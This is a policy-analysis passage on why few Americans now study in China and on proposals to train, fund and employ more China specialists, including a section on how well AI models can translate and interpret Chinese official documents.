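The count of 1,104 Americans studying in China comes from *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* by Beatrice Camp, a former American diplomat. She heard Burns explain the number at the launch of USCET's report. Before leaving Beijing, Burns had asked embassy staff for a count, and they had contacted Chinese universities. The number therefore probably describes the autumn of 2024. USCET's "fewer than 2,000" appears to be Open Doors' 1,749, rounded up.

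The two numbers measure different things as well as different years. *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China* (Martel, 2024) reports that Open Doors surveys more than 1,800 American institutions. Open Doors covers citizens and permanent residents who earn credit between the autumn and the end of the following summer, but not those taking full degrees in China.

The embassy asked Chinese universities, so it could find Americans taking full degrees. It would have missed students who came only for the summer, anyone at a university that didn't reply, and probably some students at centres run by American universities. A yearly total is normally higher than a count on a particular date because some students leave before others arrive.

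Burns's earlier figures, as reported by AmCham China, support this explanation. The Open Doors count was 1.3 times his figure for 2022–23 and 2.2 times his figure for 2023–24. If the ratio for 2024–25 fell between those two, the Open Doors count would be about 1,500 to 2,400 American students in China. However, AmCham China's numbers are not always reliable. It gives 369,548 as the number of Americans studying abroad in 2018–19, but that is the number of Chinese students in the United States.

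The latest Open Doors announcement, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026), was published on 16 November 2026. It reports that 313,824 Americans studied abroad for credit in 2024–25, 5 percent more than the year before. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all received record numbers. The announcement does not give the number of students who went to China.

The number of Americans studying in China has fallen much more than the number studying abroad overall. By 2023–24, the overall number had recovered to about 86 percent of its 2018–19 level, while the number in China had reached only 15 percent. If study in China had recovered to the same extent, about 10,000 Americans would have studied there that year instead of 1,749.

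Taiwan has replaced only some of the study places lost on the mainland. In 2018–19 it received 1,270 American students, about a ninth of the mainland's total. In 2023–24 it was the 26th most popular destination, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025 Taiwan* (2026), and China was 30th. Taiwan must therefore have received more students than the mainland's 1,749, but no more than about 8,000, because 25 other places ranked above it and Italy, Spain and Britain alone took well over a third of all students. Even at that maximum, Taiwan and the mainland together would have received fewer American students than the mainland alone did before the pandemic.

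Most of the 1,749 students were probably in China only briefly. Across all destinations, 62 percent of Americans who studied abroad in 2024–25 went for the summer or for eight weeks or less. If that share applied to China in 2023–24, only about 660 students stayed for a semester or more. USCET also found that postgraduate numbers had fallen even further than the total. Longer stays matter most for the supply of specialists, but nobody publishes an exact count of them.

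China's government reports far higher numbers because it counts visits. In 2023 Xi Jinping invited 50,000 young Americans to China over five years. AmCham China found that each of China's five diplomatic missions in the United States had to send 2,000 people a year, and that the total seemed to include school pupils on trips of one or two weeks. In 2026 Xinhua announced that China had reached the target early. Xi then made a new offer of 100,000 places over the next five years during the September summit in Washington, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Should young Americans study in China?*

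USCET did not expect the trips to affect the supply of specialists directly in the short or medium term, though a short visit may persuade a teenager to take up Chinese. Meeting the new target would not necessarily produce anyone who can read Chinese AI standards.

Far more Chinese students study in the United States. American universities had 254,458 of them in 2025–26, down 4 percent from the previous year. The two totals measure different kinds of study, as Ng points out, but the difference is large enough that Chinese ministries will find it much easier to hire people who have lived in America than American agencies will to hire people who have lived in China.

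### What the 2026 study found

USCET's working group made the most thorough recent study of why Americans have stopped going to China. David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the group, whose seven other members included Mark Lambert, the State Department's China coordinator until January 2025; Jean Oi, a Stanford political scientist; and Dennis Wilder, one of the few analysts Mattis thought had met the standard in Oksenberg's 1977 memo.

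Between September 2025 and January 2026 the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, and most of its members went to Beijing in December. Of the 57 entries on its published list, 32 are universities, academies and study programmes, most of which would benefit from more exchanges. But the group also spoke to the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, none of which has an incentive to play down the risks.

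The group found broad agreement that the United States needs people with recent experience living in China. It also found that serious research there is still possible. The research scholars can do varies widely by field and institution, and many Chinese academics still want American visitors. People already in China are the best judges of which archives are open, but the American academic centres that could give this advice are short of money because fewer students are coming.

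American universities also deal with these problems alone. The US and Chinese governments hold regular talks on trade, finance, military communications and drugs, but not on education, so a university whose researcher cannot get a visa has no established forum for raising the case.

The study warned of a "critical shortage" but did not count China specialists or specify how few would be critical. The US Embassy in Beijing paid for the study and was also among the bodies consulted. The group's eight recommendations concern training in China, and it did not ask whether the government or think tanks would have jobs for the people trained.

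The group also limited itself to the social sciences and humanities, which it argued carry less risk than science and engineering and should face looser rules. Research on Chinese AI policy doesn't fit this division well. A political scientist who interviews engineers in Hangzhou about how their company complies with safety standards is doing social science, but a university's security office could easily class the project as AI research.

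### Restrictions in the United States

Several states have made it harder for their public universities to deal with China. A 2023 Florida law requires state universities to get approval before making agreements with Chinese institutions. In November 2024, the governor of Texas banned state employees, including those at public universities, from travelling to China for work. USCET found that such measures had led universities to cancel study trips and, in some places, to ban orders of books and datasets from China.

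The last of these restrictions affects even researchers who don't travel. Those who can't visit China depend more on published material, some of which is available only from Chinese suppliers. Private universities are exempt from most state rules, so USCET sees a growing gap between them and public universities. If it continues, students at expensive private universities will have better access to China than students at the public universities that most American students attend.

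Under federal research security rules, universities wrote procedures to protect laboratory work from theft, then often applied them to every department. A researcher studying village elections in China may face the same checks as a chip designer, and may decide to study another country.

In August 2026 the University of North Carolina withdrew its study-abroad programme in China. Levine and Doshi blame new federal restrictions on universities' ties to China. They say the restrictions are unclear and that some universities have concluded that even sending undergraduates abroad is too risky. This is a reasonable response from a university lawyer who doesn't know what the rules allow, since the university gains little from a small programme and could lose much more in federal grants. If they are right, vague rules can stop activities they were never meant to ban.

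Some students would not go to China even if every restriction were lifted. Ng interviewed Josh Lipman, a 20-year-old who studies public policy at George Washington University. Lipman had considered Europe, Australia and Japan for a semester abroad, but said that China "just isn't really on people's radar". Surveillance worried him somewhat, though not enough to rule China out. Lipman is only one student, but students learn about foreign programmes from friends who have been on them, and hardly any of his friends could have been to China.

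### Restrictions and dangers in China

China refuses visas to some American scholars because of what they study, according to USCET, which believes the obstacles are deliberate attempts to prevent politically sensitive research. Scholars who get in face more censorship, and official anti-spying campaigns have made some Chinese institutions afraid to host them. These restrictions may have little effect on a specialist on poetry, but they will greatly affect someone who wants to ask how the Communist Party supervises AI companies.

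The ordinary visa process is also a burden because students must appear in person at the embassy or at the consulate responsible for their state. AmCham China describes a student from Colorado who had to go to Chicago, where the only affordable last-minute flight cost $600. It estimates that getting to China costs between $1,350 and $3,370 before tuition, rent or food. The inconvenience is partly due to American policy, since the Trump administration ordered China to close its Houston consulate in July 2020. The embassy in Washington now handles applicants from more than 20 states.

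The most serious danger for visitors to China is not being allowed to leave. China sometimes imposes exit bans, which people often discover only at the airport. Levine and Doshi report that by September 2026 the State Department had also designated two American academics as wrongfully detained after they travelled to China for academic purposes. One is Min Zin, whose designation the department announced in August. The designation means that the US government considers the detention unjustified, and it moves the case to the president's envoy for hostages.

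Both USCET and Levine and Doshi stress that such cases are rare and that nearly all American students in China have no trouble. But the people whose expertise would be most useful, such as future AI analysts, probably face the highest risk, though still a low one. The Chinese authorities have more interest in someone who asks detailed questions about advanced technology and may later work for the American government than in an undergraduate taking beginner Mandarin.

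### Government analysts and Radio Free Asia

Federal agencies that study China also lost staff in 2025. They announced cuts for each organisation as a whole and did not publish how many of the people leaving worked on China.

The State Department laid off 1,353 people in July 2025, 246 of them diplomats. Its office for coordinating China policy, known as China House, was still operating after the layoffs, when USCET's group consulted it. In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent. One target of the cuts was a centre that tracked attempts by China, Russia and other governments to influence American opinion.

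The CIA planned to cut about 1,200 posts over several years, partly through early retirement and reduced hiring. Its director, John Ratcliffe, had made China a priority, so the number of China analysts could have stayed the same or risen. However, early retirement is especially harmful in this field because it removes the people who lived in China when it was easier to do so, and today's applicants have had far fewer chances to gain the same experience.

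In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office that studied long-term military competition, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's new priorities. The office had paid for outside research on China for decades, including translations of Chinese military writing, which commercial publishers had little reason to fund.

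The cuts also affected two research bodies created by Congress. The US Institute of Peace, where Levine had worked on the China programme, dismissed nearly all its staff in March 2025. The Wilson Center, which had an institute devoted to China and the United States, put most of its roughly 130 employees on leave in April. Both cuts removed jobs in which specialists could publish their work, though neither was aimed at China research.

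President Trump ordered a federal hiring freeze on his first day back in office, and it affected newcomers most. Students who accept a Boren Award promise to work for the government for at least a year, usually in national security. The freeze made it harder for people whose training the government had just funded to keep that promise.

Radio Free Asia lost more than any of these bodies. Congress created it in the 1990s to broadcast news to Asian countries without a free press. In March 2025 the agency that oversees US international broadcasting cancelled its grant, in a wider cut that also took most of Voice of America off the air. In May the station announced about 280 layoffs in Washington. A judge had ordered the government to restore its money, but an appeals court suspended the order. The station stopped producing news at the end of October 2025, then resumed some broadcasts to China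 in February 2026 after Congress approved new funds.

The station's audience was in Asia, but American researchers also used its reporting. Its Uyghur journalists were among the first to reveal the mass detention camps in Xinjiang, partly by calling local police stations and asking officers how many people they were holding. Translation software can't replace this work, because there was no document to translate until the journalists called.

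## Proposals to train and employ more specialists, and what they would cost

A shortage of specialists can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Too few Americans may be learning Chinese and studying Chinese politics, and those who do may not find jobs. Specialists may lack access to China or to its documents. Funders may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

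### The price list of 2022

Schneider and Prasad ended their 2022 post with ideas for donors and estimated the cost of most of them, which few other writers on the subject have done. These estimates are rough, as are their headcounts.

| Idea | Price | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised first jobs at think tanks, some with paid language study | $10 million over two years | Jobs, and to some extent supply |
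| A full survey of the field | About $1 million | Judgement among funders |
| A new research institution modelled on CSET | $3 million a year for at least three years | Jobs |
| Monitoring of Chinese progress in a few technologies | $3 million a year | Jobs, on a small scale |
| Reports on urgent questions, such as how Chinese experts discuss AI safety | At least $500,000 each | Jobs, mostly for established scholars |
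| An archive of Chinese government documents, and translation software designed for them | Low millions | Access |

The whole list, including one report and one year of monitoring, would cost roughly $25 million to $30 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research in a single award.

CSET started with $11 million a year, which would pay for about 300 hours of flying an F-35, at around $35,000 to $40,000 an hour. One or two jets fly that much in a year. The longtime CIA analyst who commented on the post was therefore right that another CSET would cost very little by the standards of the defence budget, though the analyst's joking estimate of one fighter jet training flight was far too low.

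The survey costs the least of the larger items and could guide spending on the rest. Researchers would find out how much money went into Soviet studies and whether later grants achieved less than early ones. They would also count today's China analysts and ask officials which gaps they notice most. Schneider and Prasad thought one person could answer part of this in six months. Stephen Clare, who doubted that most think tank papers have any effect, added that a donor would need to know where to find suitable young people, which institutions would supervise them well and which subjects to fund first.

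### Doubling the number of young analysts

The $10 million was meant to double the number of young analysts entering the field. Schneider estimated that people under 26 could compete for about 25 openings a year, so doubling that for two years would add 50 posts at $200,000 each. Starting salaries in 2022 were in the middle five figures, and with health insurance, office space and supervision, each post probably cost an employer $80,000 to $100,000 a year. At that rate, $200,000 would cover a junior analyst for at least two years.

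Schneider and Prasad suggested that a student could spend a summer at a think tank and, if it went well, receive a paid year of language study in Taiwan with a job waiting afterwards. This would make learning Chinese less risky, because the student would know about the job before starting the extra year.

The number of newcomers would stay doubled only while the funding lasted. Hiring 25 extra people a year for two-year terms would cost about $5 million a year indefinitely and add 50 junior analysts at any one time. If the leading think tanks hired them all, they would have 74 research assistants instead of 24, or about five for each senior fellow. According to the think tank veteran who reviewed the post, some senior scholars already dislike supervising, so a donor would have to place many of the recruits elsewhere.

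The new analysts would then compete for senior posts, which open about once a year at the leading think tanks. The same reviewer said that even people who get a first job waste much of their time looking for the next one. For the same $10 million, a donor could fund 25 four-year posts instead of 50 two-year posts. That would miss the target of doubling the intake but would probably produce more expertise, since four years is long enough to learn how one ministry works and to see some of its rules take effect.

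Applicants clearly outnumbered jobs in 2022, judging by the number of students who had asked Schneider for advice. The supply of applicants is less certain now because so few Americans study in China for more than a few weeks. A donor starting today would need to spend more of the money on language study than Schneider and Prasad had planned.

### What people have tried since 2022

No donor is known to have paid for junior posts on the scale proposed. ChinaTalk has hired several young analysts, but it funded those posts from its own subscriptions and grants. No one has published the full survey.

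The cheaper proposals have made more progress. Schneider and Prasad proposed free courses on reading Chinese political documents, and suggested paying professors to take time off from teaching to create them. In 2023 a volunteer network called the China & Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion group on China and AI. Its readings grew into the *China x AI Reference list*, which volunteers published in February 2024 and updated in June 2025. They spent only "several hours" collecting and checking material, and warn people who can't read Chinese not to form very strong views from it. The list could help grantmakers ask applicants better questions, but it can't replace language training.

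Researchers have also produced detailed work on what Chinese experts think about AI safety, one of the subjects on the 2022 list. Much of it comes from Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, which published *State of AI Safety in China* in 2023, an update in 2024 and a new edition in 2025. Wagner and colleagues recommend these reports as sources on standards, safety testing and diplomacy. Americans know much more about the subject as a result, but most of the expertise behind the reports is in Beijing. American readers would lose their best regular source if the Chinese authorities decided such work was too sensitive to publish.

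Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Wang Jisi of Peking University tried to restore access for scholars. Each visited the other's country in 2022, and their institutions held two conferences in 2023. Twelve American scholars met 17 Chinese scholars in Beijing in July, and for most of them it was the first such meeting in more than three and a half years. The second conference was in Washington in October. Kennedy thanks both governments for handling the visas quickly, so officials can evidently reduce the obstacles when they want to. The Henry Luce Foundation paid for the project, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported the Chinese participants. The project led to a book with three chapters on cooperation over AI governance. But the participants were mostly established scholars on short visits, and a doctoral student who needs a year of interviews would still have to find a Chinese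 university willing to host them.

Nobody has built the complete document archive, although CSET, DigiChina and CSIS have each translated part of what it would contain. Schneider and Prasad proposed the translation software a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is no longer worth building, because general-purpose AI models now do the same work for the price of a subscription.

### The eight recommendations of 2026

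USCET's working group made eight recommendations in March 2026, all about training Americans in China.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Say publicly that the country needs China expertise and supports exchanges | Senior US officials | Supply |
| Explain the clearance process and make clear that study in China does not disqualify anyone | Federal agencies | Supply, and government jobs |
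| Encourage China to make research easier for American scholars | US institutions, then Chinese officials and universities | Access |
| Prepare students for the risks and give them someone to call in China | Universities and policymakers | Access |
| Allow more freedom in the social sciences and humanities under research security rules | Universities and federal agencies | Access |
| Support American academic centres in China, and have them host scholars from other universities | Policymakers and universities | Access |
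| Hold regular government talks on education | Both governments | Access |
| Restore federal funding and create a new fellowship for serious scholars | Congress and the administration | Supply |

USCET doesn't estimate the cost of any of these proposals. Most would require little more than officials' time. The fellowship is the main exception, and its cost depends on its size, which USCET doesn't specify. If a year in China cost $60,000 per person, including travel, tuition and insurance, 100 fellows would cost $6 million a year. Congress approved about 13 times that much in 2026 for Title VI and Fulbright-Hays, which cover every region of the world.

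The advice on security clearances may offer the most benefit for the least money. USCET accepts that the government can't describe an ideal way to study in China, but wants it to explain which kinds of contact raise concerns. Agencies could also publish how many applicants who had studied in China received a clearance, and how long they waited. Students could then base their decisions on facts, which would reassure them if nearly all those applicants had succeeded but put some of them off if many had failed.

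The preparation USCET proposes would teach students how to protect their phones and laptops, what they can safely write in Chinese messaging apps and how intelligence officers approach foreigners. This might also help with security clearances later, because a student who recognises an approach can refuse and report it.

### Did the September summit restore any programmes?

To reduce the risks of study in China, Levine and Doshi proposed that Xi and Trump endorse particular programmes by name. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, published the day before the two presidents' meeting in Washington, listed Fulbright, the Boren Awards and the two State Department language programmes, along with possible new ones. They reasoned that China's security services would be less likely to detain students whose programme Xi had personally supported. Trump could also ask in private for a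 formal assurance.

The proposal addresses access and would cost almost nothing. It relies on an implied promise that nobody could enforce, but Beijing would embarrass Xi if it detained a Fulbright scholar a few months after he had praised the programme.

The summit did not restore any of these programmes, as far as is known. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists results including $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but nothing on student exchanges. Two weeks later, Ng still described the American programmes as suspended. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks, a fellow there and not the White House adviser of the same name, wrote that the visit may have set "a new low for substance".

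Xi made his own offer at the White House, according to Business Standard's *Xi Jinping invites 100,000 young Americans for exchanges, study in China* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance*, described it as a pledge of more student visas. The offer extends a Chinese programme but does not bring back an American one.

The visits under Xi's previous offer varied widely. Xinhua's *Chinese initiative gives fresh momentum to China-U.S. youth exchanges* (2026) mentions language classes, academic programmes and sport, and describes a voyage from Hong Kong to Shanghai on which ten American and ten Chinese students acted out a negotiation over mercury pollution. One of the Americans was a doctoral student in earth and environmental sciences. Such a trip might well lead to a career in environmental diplomacy, but it does not train students in Chinese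 politics.

If China set aside 1 percent of the 100,000 places in its new offer for a full year of study, 200 Americans could go each year. That change could matter more than the total number of places. Many students would hesitate to accept Chinese money, though. Josh Lipman, the George Washington University student whom Ng interviewed, thought students might feel more comfortable on a semester exchange run by their own university than enrolling alone at a Chinese one. The United States would probably have to choose and fund the students, and China would have to let them in.

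### Taiwan and research from a distance

Taiwan is the most common alternative to the mainland for studying Mandarin. It is safer, and students can reach a high level there. Some vocabulary differs (artificial intelligence is *rengong zhihui* in Taiwan and *rengong zhineng* on the mainland), and Taiwan uses traditional characters while the mainland uses simplified ones. A good student can learn these differences in a few months, so studying in Taiwan can solve most of the language part of the supply problem.

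Studying in Taiwan teaches students less about the party-state. USCET praises Taiwan's programmes but found that studying China only from outside cannot replace first-hand experience. A student in Taipei won't see how a Chinese company prepares for a safety inspection or learn which rules local officials ignore. However, Taiwan is the better place to study some questions about AI, because Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced chips and know a lot about the mainland's difficulties in making its own.

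Researchers can also learn a great deal without leaving the United States. Yuen Yuen Ang told Congress in 2022 that China publishes more than enough for scholars to work with, and Western authors could read Xi Jinping's published speeches without a visa. Schneider and Prasad gave an example of how little of this material Western authors had used. They wrote that nobody had published a biography of Xi until April 2022, almost 15 years after he became the likely next leader, while English readers already had well over a dozen serious biographies of Vladimir Putin. They exaggerated slightly, since Kerry Brown's *CEO, China* came out in 2016.

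Research on China from abroad depends on China continuing to make documents available. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, cut off many foreign universities' access to dissertations and some other material. Researchers who had already downloaded what they needed could keep working, which is one reason to build the archive proposed in 2022. An archive would also preserve documents that the Chinese government later deletes.

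### Analysts born in China

Some of the people best prepared for this work grew up in China. American universities have more than 250,000 Chinese students. If one in a thousand stayed to study Chinese policy, that would add about 250 people, as many as all the academics in the 2022 estimate. They would need no language training, they would recognise political slogans from school, and some would have former classmates at Chinese AI companies. Many would still need to study Chinese politics, just as most Americans would need to learn how federal agencies write rules.

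Most of the obstacles are in hiring. With few exceptions, only American citizens can get a security clearance, and a Chinese student may need ten years or more to become a citizen. Even then, investigators will ask about parents and friends in China. Universities and think tanks can hire Chinese graduates without a clearance but usually have to sponsor their visas.

Suspicion also discourages people who have done nothing wrong. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of those cases failed. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a naturalized American citizen born in China.

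Lin Zhang, the New Hampshire scholar who asked who would replace the Confucius Institutes' money, also worried in that comment about how welcome scholars of Chinese descent would be as US-China relations worsened. Zhang, who was born in China and has studied and worked in the United States since 2007, thought these scholars connected the two societies and could contribute more to policy if they had a better platform.

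The Chinese government can put pressure on specialists who have family in China. An analyst with parents in Shanghai may avoid criticising the government by name, or may find it unsafe to visit them after doing so. An employer can reduce this problem by letting staff publish without a byline, but those staff then can't build a reputation.

The simplest remedy is to create more jobs that need no security clearance. If Schneider's guess is right that most of the important information about Chinese commercial AI is public, an institution could do useful work on it without handling secrets. Several organisations in this field already work this way. A funder who wanted more Chinese-born analysts could pay their legal and visa costs, which would be small compared with the cost of teaching an American student Chinese from the beginning.

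### A public translation service

From the 1940s, the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service monitored and translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers, and university libraries could buy much of its output. Its successor, the Open Source Center, ended public access at the end of 2013.

Representative Joaquin Castro of Texas tried to revive the idea in 2022 with a bill for an Open Translation and Analysis Center, which would have published English translations of material from China, Russia and other countries. CSET's papers reportedly inspired both this bill and Senator Michael Bennet's American Technology Leadership Act, which called for a federal office to compare American progress in important technologies with that of rivals. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2023, and there is no sign that the government has opened a translation centre since.

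Such a centre would improve access to documents, including for officials and journalists who will never learn Chinese. Translation has become cheap since 2022, so a government service would now be most useful for collecting documents before they disappear, dating them, and keeping a version that everyone can cite. It could also pay specialists to check the translations of the most important texts, such as new AI standards.

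### How far AI can replace specialists

AI models now translate Chinese official documents fluently and can search thousands of them for a phrase. They can compare the draft and final versions of a regulation in minutes, which might once have taken an analyst a day or two. Wagner and colleagues point out that the Chinese government's own English translations sometimes differ from the Chinese in ways that matter. A model can compare the two versions and list the differences, so readers no longer have to rely on the official translation.

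In early 2026, ChinaTalk published *Could Claude Code Work for ChinaTalk?* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that can write software and work through a user's files. ChinaTalk called for new writers at about the same time, so it evidently still wanted human contributors.

Ang told Congress that collecting and translating documents was "tedious", but that the hardest part was knowing enough about the context to interpret them. Ang wanted the government to start training analysts for this immediately because the training would take more than a few years. In June 2025 Wagner and colleagues similarly said that machine translation could not explain why an official document uses one word and not another.

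Language models can now supply some of this context. Older translation software could only convert a sentence into English, but a user can ask a current model where a term comes from and what it has meant in earlier documents. Much of what specialists know about official language is written down, and models are good at finding it. For example, Sun and Zeng recognised that a phrase in the 2023 rules on generative AI came from a 2019 regulation. Both texts are public, so a model with access to Chinese regulations could find the same connection.

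Ang's point still applies to what nobody has written down. No document records which ministry lost an argument over the 2023 rules or how strictly an inspector in Hangzhou applies them. A model can list the two things *tongyong rengong zhineng* may mean, human-level AI and general-purpose AI, but sometimes the text doesn't settle which one its authors meant, and an analyst who knows some of them can ask.

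Someone who can't read Chinese will also find it hard to notice when a model is wrong. Asking a second model helps, but both may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar material. So the tools are most useful to people who already know the subject, and others who use them may write about China with more confidence than they should.

Nobody seems to have published a good test of how AI models compare with China specialists at interpretation. One would be fairly cheap to run. When a Chinese regulator publishes a draft rule, researchers could ask specialists, AI models, and specialists using AI models to predict how the final text will differ. They would have to use new drafts, because a model might have been trained on the final version of an old one. Paying 20 specialists $2,000 each to predict changes to a series of drafts would cost $40,000, a small fraction of the price of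 the 2022 survey.

The result would be relevant to the $10 million plan for junior posts. Research assistants have traditionally spent much of their time finding, translating and summarising documents, and many learned to interpret Chinese politics this way. If models take over that work, think tanks will have less reason to hire beginners, and in ten years there may be fewer experienced people to check the models' output. A donor who pays for junior posts now should probably require employers to have new analysts conduct interviews and make forecasts, and to give them time to study in Taiwan or China.
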